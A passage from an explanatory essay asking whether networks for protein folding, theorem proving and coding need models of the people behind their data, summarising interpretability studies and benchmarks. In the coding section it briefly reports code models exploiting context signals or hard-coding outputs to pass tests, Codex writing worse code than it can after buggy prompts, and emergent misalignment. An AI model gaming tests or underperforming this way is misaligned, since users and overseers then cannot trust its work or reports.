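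*Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) examines how three protein-folding networks build a structure. ESMFold, OpenFold (a reimplementation of AlphaFold 2) and Boltz-1 each keep one set of activations for single amino acids and another for pairs. Lu and colleagues took activations from a donor protein with a hairpin, where the chain doubles back on itself, and inserted them while the network processed a protein with a helix at the same place, or did the reverse. When they replaced both sets throughout the main part of the network, about 40 percent of roughly 10,000 attempts produced the donor's shape. Replacing only the single-amino-acid activations worked best in early layers. Replacing only the pair activations became effective later in ESMFold and OpenFold, and was effective over most of the network in Boltz-1. By the late layers, a linear probe on the pair activations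 accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in distances between amino acids.

They also found a direction for electric charge and used it to change the activations without changing the sequence. Giving both strands of a hairpin the same charge in early layers pushed them about 10 ångströms apart, several times the width of an atom. Giving two neighbouring helices opposite charges brought them closer together and often turned them into a hairpin. Like charges repel and opposite charges attract, so these results support the idea that the networks have learned some energetics. However, *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) cites evidence that protein language models mainly store patterns of joint mutation and have not learned the underlying physics. Both could be true, because a network can learn from those patterns that opposite charges tend to face each other.

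None of these experiments shows a network comparing alternative shapes. Researchers could test for this with proteins that have two stable shapes. If disturbing the activations for one shape led to the other being output, as happened with the alternative lines of play in Cruz's chess puzzles, that would suggest the network had considered both.

### What the features represent

Simon and Zou trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest version of ESM-2, which has 8 million weights. They compared the resulting features with the labels in Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that experts have annotated. In the best layer, 2,548 of 10,240 features matched a known concept, such as a type of binding site, with an F1 score above 0.5. Only 46 of the layer's 320 neurons did. The features covered up to 143 of the 433 concepts tested. Features from a copy of the network with shuffled weights matched none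 of these concepts, though hundreds of them identified particular amino acids. Some studies of ordinary language models have not found such a clear difference between trained and untrained networks.

Larger networks have features for more of the labelled concepts. Parsan, Yang and Yang, in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), found features for 233 of 476 concepts in the 3-billion-weight version of ESM-2. In the smallest version, they found features for 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder.

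*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) tests how well the local shape of a protein, such as how the chain bends and twists, predicts where a feature is active. Shape had a statistically significant relation to between 84 and 94 percent of the features in the three layers reported. But on a scale where chance is about 0.01 and perfect prediction is 1, shape scored above 0.6 for only 2 to 6 percent of these features.

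The most detailed study of a folding network is *Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which examined five layers of ESMFold's main section. A language model labelled all 8,567 features that were ever active. Geometry was the subject of 91 percent of the features for pairs of amino acids, compared with 57 percent of those for single amino acids. Liu and colleagues also measured what these layers add to ESM-2. A probe on ESM-2's activations ranked a touching pair above a non-touching pair 64 percent of the time, and adding ESMFold's features raised this to 95 percent. For properties of single amino acids, such as whether one is buried inside the protein, the features added almost nothing.

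Liu and colleagues then traced how the features influence one another, and judged about 73 percent of the links to be consistent with known biochemistry. One of the remaining links ran from features for glycine and histidine to a feature for disulfide bonds, which only cysteine can form. Such links could be errors in the network, the labels or the tracing method.

In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) studied Boltz-2, a model that predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together. Their method learns one set of features that describes both single amino acids and pairs of them. One feature marked disulfide bonds in an influenza protein, and another marked the active site of HIV's protease, an enzyme that many HIV drugs block. These two features describe chemistry, even though both viruses evolve resistance to immune defenses and drugs.

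| Network | What the study counted | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million weights | Features that match a Swiss-Prot concept, best layer (Simon and Zou) | 25 |
| ESM-2, 8 million weights | Shape-related features that shape predicts well (Setlur and colleagues) | 2–6 |
| ESM-2, 3 billion weights | Concepts that some feature matches (Parsan and colleagues) | 49 |
| Boltz-2 | Concepts that some feature locates amino acid by amino acid (Migliorini and colleagues) | 29 |
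| ESMFold | Variation in single-amino-acid activations that the features reproduce (Liu and colleagues) | 86–90 |

Only the first two rows concern the share of features that researchers can explain. In the best layer of the smallest ESM-2, about three quarters of the features match no Swiss-Prot concept, and Simon and Zou report that fewer than 20 percent of features across layers have a label. Some features lack a match because the database is incomplete. For example, one feature was active on a protein with no label for a motif called the Nudix box, but the motif is listed for that protein in another database. Simon and Zou also had a language model describe 1,200 features and use the descriptions to predict how active each would be on new proteins. The median correlation with the real activity was 0.72, which means that many features without a database label still have a pattern that can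 be described.

The ESMFold figure has a different gap because the features fail to reproduce 10 to 14 percent of the variation in the single-amino-acid activations, and whatever that part contains is unlabeled.

None of these studies looked for a model of agents, and their labelling methods would probably miss one. Liu and colleagues' language model had to assign each single-amino-acid feature to one of seven categories, such as "burial" or "disulfide", though it could also write its own label. A team of GPT-5 agents wrote descriptions of all 16,384 ESMC features. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 categories, including binding sites and structural motifs, that together contain all but 271 of these features. An annotator that receives only biological data will tend to give a biological description,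 whatever the feature does. As with weather networks, the main reason to expect no model of agents is that it would help so little with the task.

### Traces of the people who collected the data

People decide which proteins to sequence and which structures to measure. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design* (Hunklinger and Ferruz, 2025) notes that sequence databases sample species and regions of the world unevenly, and that protein language models can come to favour the overrepresented groups. Medical interest similarly skews the structural data, since laboratories have measured the structure of HIV's protease many times. A network can learn these imbalances as frequencies, just as it can learn that faces tend to be near the middle of photographs.

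The sequences themselves also contain traces of agents. Laboratories often add six histidines to one end of a protein, because a row of histidines sticks to nickel and makes the protein easy to purify. A network can predict the last two from the first four without modeling why they were added. Many HIV sequences carry drug-resistance mutations, and a patient's prescriptions would help to predict them. But these mutations tend to occur together, so the rest of the sequence already provides much of the same information.

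Designed proteins are the proteins most like human writing, because someone chose a purpose for each. Researchers could measure how much that purpose matters by giving a network the designer's intended target as an extra input. Even a large gain in accuracy on designed proteins would have little effect on the overall score, since they are a tiny fraction of the billions of sequences in the training data. The gain also might not come from modeling an agent, because "binds this target" is a physical property as well as a designer's goal.

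### Designing proteins for people

Biohub used ESMFold2, which predicts structures from ESMC's activations, to design proteins that bind to five targets important in cancer and immunology. In laboratory tests, 36 to 88 percent of the small designs bound their targets, and 15 to 29 percent of the antibody-based designs did. One target was PD-L1, which tumours use to evade the immune system. People chose it for medical reasons, but the design process needs only the target and a measure of how well a candidate binds. The goal comes from outside the network, just as AlphaZero's goal comes from the rules of chess.

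The task changes when the input is a written request, such as one for an enzyme that removes egg stains in a cold wash. Taken literally, this describes an enzyme that digests egg protein at about 20 °C. The writer presumably also wants it to survive detergent, leave wool undamaged and cost little to make. If two enzymes fit the words equally well but one destroys wool, a network that uses only the words has a loss of 1 bit when it predicts which one the writer accepted. A network that infers the writer's goals can predict the choice much better. Training on such requests therefore rewards modeling agents, while training on database entries such as "binds zinc" hardly does.

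Intentions matter even more if the network has to decide whether to help. A request for a protein that blocks a nerve receptor could come from someone who studies pain or from someone who wants to make a poison, and the same sequence would serve both. Developers could leave this decision and the interpretation of vague requests to a person or a separate language model. A network trained only on proteins would then receive a physical specification, such as a target and a temperature, and would not need information about who wrote it.

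## Does proving theorems require a model of agents?

Whether a theorem follows from its assumptions doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. But people wrote most of the mathematics that a network can learn from. They chose which theorems to state, what to call them and how to prove them. A network might therefore get better at proving theorems by modelling those people. Even if it doesn't model them, it might learn to plan from long proofs.

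### A proof that a computer can check

A formal proof spells out every step in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Many AI researchers use a language called Lean. This small example adapts one from *LeanTree* (2025), which describes a tool for proof search:

```
example (a b : Nat) (h : b = 0) : a - b = a := by
  subst h
  exact Nat.sub_zero a
```

The first line gives the statement to prove: if a and b are natural numbers and b = 0, then a − b = a. The letter h names the assumption that b = 0. The other two lines are tactics, commands that change what remains to be proved. The first uses h to replace b with 0, which changes a − b = a to a − 0 = a. The second cites the library theorem that a − 0 = a, which completes the proof. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that applies the rules of logic, then checks the proof and accepts it. If the last line had cited `Nat.sub_self`,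 the theorem that a − a = 0, Lean would have rejected the proof.

Lean users call the formula that remains to be proved the "goal", as *Learning an Effective Premise Retrieval Model for Efficient Mathematical Formalization* (2025) explains. A prover has to represent this formula to choose a sensible step. A researcher who decoded it from the prover's activations would have found part of the input, which is no evidence that the prover wants anything or represents someone who does.

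Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, treat each tactic as a function that turns one state of the proof into another. If L(T) is the starting state for a theorem T, and ∅ is the state in which nothing remains, the tactics t₁, …, tₖ prove T when

tₖ(… t₂(t₁(L(T))) …) = ∅.

A prover's success rate on a theorem T is the total probability it gives to valid proofs of T. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on who stated the theorem or why, and every valid proof counts equally.

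Predicting the proofs that people wrote is a different training task from proving theorems. Suppose many theorems can be proved either by induction or by algebra. Half of all authors choose induction nine times in ten, and the other half choose algebra just as often. A predictor that has inferred an author's preference from earlier proofs has an average loss of 0.469 bits on this choice, compared with 1 bit for a predictor that ignores the author. If training instead rewards any proof that Lean accepts, knowing the author's preference does not increase the reward.

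### What a prover gains from knowing people's habits

Information about people can still help a prover that only has to satisfy the checker, because people wrote the library it uses. According to *Lean Finder* (2025), Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains more than 230,000 theorems. Picking out one of them with no guidance takes log₂ 230,000, or about 17.8 bits. Mathlib's naming rule narrows the choice. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) includes the rule in its instructions for AI agents that tidy up Lean code: a theorem's name describes its conclusion. For example, `add_comm` is the theorem that addition is commutative, so a + b = b + a. If the rule leaves ten possible names, picking the right one takes only 3.3 bits. But a network can learn the rule as a pattern without modelling the people who follow it.

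Lean Finder is a search tool for mathematicians, designed around what they are likely to mean by a query. Inferring their intention is useful because a vague query fits many theorems. A prover that searches with the exact formula it has to prove does not need to infer anyone's intention.

Competition problems also reflect the choices of the people who set them. They are nearly always true and solvable in a few hours, and they seldom include irrelevant assumptions. A prover can save effort by relying on these regularities, though they sometimes fail. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind prover described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), solved a 2004 Olympiad problem without using one of the assumptions in the translated version, so it had proved a more general theorem. A solver convinced that the setters had included every assumption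 for a reason might have wasted time trying to use it.

Provers can depend heavily on how people write mathematics. Olejniczak and colleagues found that a prover could go from nearly always proving a theorem to almost never proving it after a change as minor as reordering the statement's arguments. The mathematics was the same, so the prover had probably learned from more examples in one form than in the other.

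Their remedy is to divide the attempts among several equivalent wordings. Suppose a prover succeeds 1 percent of the time with one wording and 50 percent with another. Eight attempts at the first wording have about an 8 percent chance of producing a proof, while four attempts at each wording have a 94 percent chance. This makes up for the prover's sensitivity to wording without using any information about who wrote the statement.

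Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested how much language models rely on names when proving theorems. Li took 68 elementary theorems about natural numbers from a teaching game in which players build up arithmetic from its axioms, and replaced the names of definitions and theorems with increasingly random strings. Li gave the five models all the earlier results they needed. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved significantly fewer theorems when the names were scrambled. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, and the specialised prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no significant loss, though all five models took longer.

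Meaningful names were therefore helpful but not essential for these theorems. Scrambling the names preserved the structure of arithmetic, so a model could in principle have recognised it, though Li saw no sign of this in the models' answers. All five models had also been trained on human text, and scrambling the names did not remove whatever they had learned from it about people.

### Planning with nobody to predict

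Planning helps with long proofs, no matter who wrote the training data. Olejniczak and colleagues point out that a tactic can lose information, for example by replacing x > 1 with the weaker x > 0. If a later step needs the stronger fact, the prover gets stuck, just as a careless push in Sokoban can make a level unsolvable. The prover can backtrack, but trying every sequence is impractical, because with 30 plausible tactics at each step there are about 6 × 10¹⁴ sequences of ten.

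New theorems often need new proofs, and in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, this kind of variety favours learned search. The reward for a valid proof supplies the goal, as winning does in Go. But unlike Go, theorem proving has no opponent whose replies the prover must predict.

*Learned Interventions in Lean 4 grind* (2026) gives a small example of useful lookahead. The tactic `grind` tries to finish proofs automatically, and sometimes has to split a problem into cases. A model trained to choose the next split from fixed features of the problem did no better than chance. The paper instead adds a lookahead that takes little compute and runs only when ordinary `grind` has failed. This evidence covers only one predictor and one kind of choice, and a larger network might recognise good splits without lookahead.

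### Where human data enter

The main designs for provers differ in how much they take from people.

| System | Theorems in training | Proofs in training | Other human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 100 million, machine-made | Machine-made | None |
| AlphaProof | About a million human problems, and variations on problems | Mainly its own, checked by Lean | Used to pretrain its language model |
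| General language models | Human and machine-made | Human and machine-made | Books, websites, code and much else |

Trinh and colleagues produced AlphaGeometry's training data in four steps.

1. A program generated nearly a billion random sets of premises, each describing a geometric figure.
2. A symbolic engine, which applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra, deduced everything it could from each set.
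3. The program traced each conclusion back to the premises and deductions it depended on.
4. If a proof used points that were not needed to state the conclusion, the program moved their construction from the premises into the proof.

The fourth step taught the network to add useful points to a figure. Suppose a triangle has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If the engine cannot find a proof, the network can add D, the midpoint of BC. The three sides of triangle ABD then equal the three sides of triangle ACD, and the engine can finish the proof.

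AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 Olympiad problems. The engine alone solved 14. It solved 18 with human-devised rules for adding points, and 15 when GPT-4 suggested the points. AlphaGeometry's network was thus much better at suggesting points than GPT-4 despite being trained on no human text, although GPT-4, which was trained on a great deal of text, had no special training for this task.

AlphaGeometry's training data are closer to agent-free than the maze solutions described earlier. A maze solver looks for a path to a chosen destination, whereas AlphaGeometry's engine deduced whatever followed from its premises, and the program picked out the conclusions afterwards. Yet each example reads as though someone had added a point to reach the conclusion. By learning to predict these examples, the network learned to choose a means to a given end, although no agent had pursued that end in the data.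 It may do this by recognising which constructions suit which conclusions, without computing what will follow from them.

People still influenced the data by supplying the rules of geometry and the list of possible constructions, which includes the centroid and other points that geometers had found useful.

AlphaProof relies more on human work. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) explains that it combines a pretrained language model with the reinforcement learning method of AlphaZero. Another model translated about a million human problems into Lean. AlphaProof searched for proofs or disproofs and trained on each one that Lean accepted. At the 2024 Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, after people had translated them into Lean. A new version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42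 points, one short of a gold medal, and took up to three days on a problem. Google DeepMind published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025.

Translating a problem into Lean rewards modelling the writer more than proving the translated statement does. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n² ≥ n for every number n. This is true for whole numbers but false for n = ½, so the translator has to work out which numbers the writer had in mind. The Lean statement specifies which numbers are meant, so the prover doesn't have to infer this.

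Progress since then has been very fast. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a competition for university students in North America. By November 2026, a general language model could solve such problems without task-specific training. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public proving service that runs on one such model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The service proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems, and completed 850 of 866 program-verification tasks.

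### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof takes up about 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

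- Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check that compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel then checked the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems rely on and found no errors.

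A computer can settle the last three grounds without knowing anything about the author. The first depends on people, because it concerns whether a formula expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement.

The proof shows how much a language model can now contribute to mathematics, but not whether the work required models of agents. Claude had learned from human text, so it had models of people regardless of whether they helped with the mathematics. Its success was about equally likely whether or not those models were necessary, so it is little evidence either way.

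Human text could also have helped through its mathematics alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report in which the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A prover can apply a theorem from 1980 without knowing what its author was trying to achieve. The same report describes months of repeated work guided by an expert. Claude had to interpret Alpöge's requests during those months, and a model of what Alpöge wanted would have helped with that, but following guidance is a different task from proving the theorem.

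### What researchers have found inside provers

No published study appears to have tested whether a theorem prover has a model of agents. The closest work concerns informal reasoning, progress through a proof and logical deduction.

Kirtania and Iyer (2025), in *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving*, looked for a direction in a prover's activations that corresponds to reasoning in ordinary language. They collected about 7,400 pairs of prompts for the same proof step, where only one prompt in each pair included an explanation in words, and took the difference between the average activations. Adding 0.8 times this difference to the activations made the prover write comments that explained its reasoning. On miniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems, the success rate of the strongest of three provers rose from 48.2 to 66.4 percent, while the other two improved by 1.5 and 3.7 percentage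 points. Random directions did not produce the same gains.

Steering raised the number of problems solved to 162, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's figures for the unsteered prover range from 117 to 128. Most of the improvement came from fairly short proofs. The number of proofs with fewer than five steps rose from 76 to 94, while the number with more than 30 steps stayed at 11. If steering had activated long-range planning, the number of long proofs should have risen too. The prover also sometimes succeeded when its comments were wrong.

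The result resembles Wang and colleagues' finding that a language model solved more mathematics problems when its answer began with "Okay". In both cases, a small change led the model to use a way of reasoning it had already learned, probably from people's explanations. But the steering direction doesn't represent any particular person's goal, beliefs or skill.

In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights to predict how many steps remain in a proof. The examples came from about 80,000 proofs that the prover Reprover had found. Given only the current proof state, the model was 62.5 percent accurate, with an average error of 5.1 steps. When it also received the tactics used so far, its accuracy rose to 75.8 percent and its average error fell to 3.2 steps. Guiding Reprover's search with these predictions helped it prove more of the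 theorems from Mathlib.

It is surprising that past tactics help so much, because the current state fixes what remains to be proved, and the shortest way to finish doesn't depend on how the prover got there. But the model had to predict the length of the proof that Reprover actually found, which also depends on Reprover's approach. George and colleagues suggest that the earlier tactics reveal the overall strategy. If so, the model infers something about how an agent works from its past steps, as a predictor infers a walker's destination.

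There are simpler explanations. The number of steps so far may indicate whether a proof is long, and past tactics may make a complicated state easier to interpret. Giving the model only the number of past steps would test the first explanation. The study also provides little evidence about planning inside provers, because the model that predicts the remaining steps is separate from the prover that chooses them. To test for planning, researchers would have to decode and alter later tactics inside the prover.

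*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) examined the activations of networks that solve logic puzzles, though not networks that prove mathematical theorems. A linear probe tested whether the activations showed which intermediate statements were provable. In networks with more layers, this information became clearer across the whole puzzle. The pattern suggests forward chaining, which starts from the given facts and keeps adding whatever follows from them, as AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine does. Forward chaining can reach the desired conclusion without using that conclusion to choose any step, so a network could solve these puzzles without planning.

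### Matching two provers

To find out what human data contribute, researchers could train two provers with the same network design, amount of text and computation, one on machine-made mathematics and the other on human mathematics. If the second proved more theorems, there could be several reasons, and researchers would need two intermediate versions to distinguish between them.

| Training data | What an improvement on the row above would measure |
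|---|---|
| Machine-made theorems and proofs, random names | – |
| Mathlib theorems, machine-made proofs, random names | The value of knowing which theorems people state |
| Mathlib theorems, human proofs, random names | The value of seeing how people prove them |
| Mathlib theorems, human proofs, human names | The value of the names people choose |

Mathlib is far smaller than AlphaGeometry's collection of 100 million theorems, so the machine-made collection would have to be cut down to match. The three versions that use Mathlib should also share the same theorems, which means they can use only theorems that a program can prove. All four provers need the same amount of search in testing. AlphaGeometry solved 21 problems instead of 25 when Trinh and colleagues reduced the number of constructions it kept under consideration from 512 to 8, and it also solved 21 when they separately left out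 the first stage of its training.

A prover trained on Mathlib may do better on problems set by people simply because they are familiar, so half of the test should be machine-made theorems that nobody selected for elegance or difficulty. If the advantage of human data disappeared on that half, it probably came from familiarity with the kinds of problems people set. With 1,000 theorems in each half and success rates near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference between two provers on either half would be about 2.2 percentage points. A gap of five points would be fairly clear, provided it also appeared in provers trained from other random starting points.

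Even a clear benefit from human proofs wouldn't establish that the prover models the people who wrote them, because the proofs might just contain good techniques. Mathlib's files list their authors, so researchers could train a probe on the prover's activations to identify who wrote an unfinished proof, using the prover trained on machine-made mathematics as a baseline. They could then delete the direction the probe uses. If the prover predicted human proofs less well but proved just as many theorems, its model of authors would be helping with prediction but not with proving. Deleting random directions would again be a necessary control.

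A final stage could give all four provers the same reinforcement learning, with Lean checking their proofs. If their success rates converged, human data would have only sped up learning, as human games did in Go. Convergence is less certain in advanced mathematics, where progress depends on definitions that took people decades to find. The prover trained on Mathlib's theorems with machine-made proofs and random names would be especially informative there, because it would have those definitions but very little information about the people who wrote them.

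## Does writing code require a model of agents?

A computer runs a program by fixed rules, much as Lean checks a proof, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. But people write programs for other people to use and maintain, and a program can run without errors while doing something nobody wanted. How much a network gains from modelling people depends on which coding task it learns. For example, this Python function returns the three highest numbers in a list:

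```
def top3(scores):
    return sorted(scores, reverse=True)[:3]
```

The first part sorts the numbers from highest to lowest, and `[:3]` keeps the first three. The function could appear in at least five training tasks.

| Task | Example | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a program's output | Give the value of `top3([5, 9, 7, 9])` | The rules of Python |
| Find a faster equivalent | Return the same lists in less time | The outputs and a clock |
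| Pass given tests | Write a function for which `top3([5, 9, 7, 1])` is `[9, 7, 5]` | The tests |
| Predict human-written code | Continue a file after `def top3(scores):` | What the author wrote next |
| Carry out a vague request | "Show the best players on the home page" | Whether the person is satisfied |

*Coding tasks, from those that depend least on people to those that depend most.*

### Predicting what a program does

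The call `top3([5, 9, 7, 9])` returns `[9, 9, 7]`, the three highest numbers in the list. Information about who wrote the function doesn't help a predictor that can carry out its steps. A weaker predictor might guess the answer from the function's name, which reflects the author's purpose, but this shortcut fails when the code has a bug. If the author had left out `reverse=True`, the function would return the three lowest numbers, `[5, 7, 9]`, and a prediction based on the author's purpose would be wrong. Tracking the program's state, meaning the values it holds after each step, would work better.

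Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, looked for representations of program states in a language model trained on programs that no human wrote. They generated 500,000 programs, each a random sequence of six to ten commands for a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. The robot could move, turn left or right, and pick up or put down markers. Each training example contained five starting grids, the grid that the program produced from each, and then the program, but none of the grids in between.

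After training the network to predict this text, Jin and Rinard had it write programs for new pairs of grids. As it wrote, they tested whether probes could read the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The average accuracy across the three was 63 percent for a linear probe and 82 percent for a more powerful two-layer probe.

A powerful probe might compute the robot's state itself from a record of the commands. To check this, Jin and Rinard trained new probes on the same activations to predict where the robot would have been if the commands had meant something else. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new meanings should have been just as easy for the probes to learn. Swapping left and right lowered the linear probe's score by 5.9 percentage points and the two-layer probe's by 1.7. Reassigning all the commands, so that, for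 example, "turn right" moved the robot forward, lowered the scores by 10.1 and 6.2 points. The network therefore seems to track the state under the real meanings. But the two-layer probe still scored 76 percent on meanings the network had never learned, so it must have computed part of the state itself.

Jin and Rinard also found signs that the network represents states the program has not reached yet. The two-layer probe predicted the state two commands ahead with 77.3 percent accuracy, compared with the 75.6 percent someone would score by knowing the current state perfectly and assuming it wouldn't change. Jin and Rinard suggest that the network encodes what it "intends" to write. However, its input includes the final grids, so the probe may have read where the robot would end up rather than a plan for getting there. Nainani and colleagues later removed a planned "1" from a Python program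 by suppressing a feature, which is stronger evidence of planning in code, though only over a few tokens.

### Finding a faster program

Sorting a million scores takes around 20 comparisons per score. A function that goes through the list once, keeping the three highest scores so far, returns the same result with little more than one comparison per score, so it is a better `top3` for long lists. Knowing the user could help a network predict how long the lists will be. If the developers supply typical lists and time the program on them, the network doesn't need to predict their length.

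*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a system that finds faster programs by playing a single-player game. Each move adds one low-level machine instruction, and the reward depends on whether the program sorts test lists correctly and how fast it runs. Google DeepMind (2023) reported in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* that AlphaDev's algorithms surpassed ones that scientists and engineers had refined over decades. They made a widely used C++ library up to 70 percent faster at sorting short sequences and about 1.7 percent faster for sequences of more than 250,000 elements.

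AlphaDev's task resembles Sokoban more than chess. An instruction can interfere with later ones, so looking ahead may help, but AlphaDev has no opponent to predict. People chose sorting as the problem and speed as the measure, and AlphaDev could improve on their programs without representing why anyone wanted a list sorted.

### Passing the tests

Many different programs pass the single test in the table. If the score depends only on that test, they all score the same, and knowing about the test's author doesn't help. Jin and Rinard's network learned a task of this kind from random programs. Given five pairs of grids, it wrote a program that worked for all five in 92.4 percent of new cases. As with AlphaGeometry's proofs, the program in each training example came first and produced the result, although the example looked as though someone had written the program to achieve that result.

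A function that returns `[9, 7, 5]` for every input also passes the test. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) warns that code-writing models may exploit signals in their context in ways that conflict with the intended behaviour. Developers can make this harder by hiding some tests, but then modelling the person who wrote them can help the network pass. Suppose a hidden test uses the list `[5, 9, 7, 9]`. If the numbers are players' scores, the test's author probably wants both nines, since two players tied for first place. If they are prices in a shop and the function lists the three highest, the author may want each price only once. The visible test is consistent with both, so a network that can infer what the function is for will pass more often. Adding one visible test with a repeated number would remove that advantage.

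### Predicting what a programmer will write

To predict code on GitHub, a network has to estimate which of several correct versions the author will choose and whether the author will make a mistake. Suppose half of all programmers are beginners, who make a mistake in 30 percent of their functions, and half are experts, who make one in 2 percent. If the first function in a file contains a mistake, the author is a beginner with probability 0.94, and the chance of a mistake in the next function rises from 16 to 28 percent. A predictor that ignores skill has an average loss of 0.63 bits on whether a function contains a mistake, compared with 0.51 bits for one that is given the author's skill. Training on prediction therefore rewards estimating skill, and a network that does so should write worse code after code that contains mistakes.

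*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reported this pattern in Codex, an early OpenAI model trained on GitHub code. Codex produced more bugs when its prompt contained code with subtle bugs, even when the prompt also told it to write correct code. The paper treats this as misalignment because Codex wrote better code after good examples, so it was evidently capable of better code than it produced after the buggy ones.

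Another possible explanation discussed in the paper is that Codex made mistakes because the input was unusual. According to the paper, this is unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub has plenty of poor code and the bugs were of common kinds, such as counting one too many.

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gives more reason for caution. Its main comparison tested four models, the largest with 6 billion weights, on completing half-written programs. The models produced a working program 41 to 55 percent of the time when the existing code was sound, but only 0.5 to 3.1 percent of the time when it contained a potential bug, which was worse than when they started from scratch. A model with 16 billion weights gave similar results. The paper suggests that the models may have overlooked the small change that introduced the potential bug and continued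 with a common pattern, or failed to work around the bug because good code rarely contains such workarounds. Neither explanation involves the code's author. A continuation that would have been perfect after sound code usually fails after buggy code in this test, so the drop doesn't show that the models imitated a careless programmer.

A cleaner test would put the bug in a finished function and have the model write an unrelated one. The model would then have no bug to work around, so a rise in mistakes would suggest that it had lowered its estimate of the author. But the model might instead have inferred that the file has many bugs, which leads to much the same predictions as inferring that the author is a beginner. Karvonen's chess network estimated players' skill, so it is plausible that a code model estimates the author's.

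Skill is also different from intention, since an expert who writes a buggy `top3` for a debugging lesson will write good code in the next file. The best evidence that models connect code with the intentions behind it is the work on emergent misalignment, where training on insecure code made models malicious unless the users in the training examples had a legitimate reason to want it.

### Satisfying the person who asked

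The request "Show the best players on the home page" doesn't specify whether to show three players or ten, whether to count this week's scores or all scores, or whether tied players share a place. A network that chose at random between the two options for each would get all three right one time in eight. A network that had inferred the page's purpose could do far better.

Tests capture only part of what people want from a program. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real problems in open-source projects. It found that maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, would have rejected roughly half of these changes, even after allowing for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. The changes came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, and METR notes that, unlike human programmers,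 these agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) presented a benchmark that grades code changes by whether a maintainer would accept them. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes a harder version released in October. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, and each spent over 40 hours per task. They also wrote the grading criteria, and a change that fails a "blocking" criterion scores zero. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5 percent, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8 percent.

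Cognition contrasts its tasks with one from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. That task is to produce a faster version of a program that compares networks of points and lines. The prompt lists the features to leave out, the kinds of input to handle and the required speed, which is at least 5,000 times that of the original. Cognition says models have become very good at following such instructions but struggle to infer users' intentions and respect unstated constraints.

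The scores don't isolate that difficulty. The reference solutions in FrontierCode 2.0 change 89 percent more lines than those in the previous version, so a model could fail because the work is long. Some of the unstated constraints also don't require a model of any person. A network can learn from the existing code how a project names its functions, or that it already has a function for sorting players. To measure how much the models lose by having to infer the maintainers' wishes, Cognition could run the same tasks with every criterion written into the prompt and see how much the scores rise.

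One group of criteria, which Cognition calls thoroughness, seems to depend more directly on purpose. An example is fixing every instance of a bug when the user has mentioned only one. Suppose a user complains that the home page shows the worst players. The cause is that `top3` lacks `reverse=True`, and the function for the golf page lacks it too. A network that follows the rule "fix the same bug everywhere" would change both functions and break the golf page, because the lowest score wins in golf. A more detailed rule could cover golf, and another could cover race times, but a network that understands what the pages are for needs neither. The pages' purpose plays the same role here as the walker's destination did in the changing mazes.

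### Can a complete specification replace the person?

The obvious reply is that the user should say exactly what the program must do. A formal specification does this for every possible input. For `top3`, it could require four things:

1. The result is in descending order.
2. It contains three numbers, or all of them if the list has fewer than three.
3. The result and the numbers left out together make up the original list.
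4. No number left out is higher than any number in the result.

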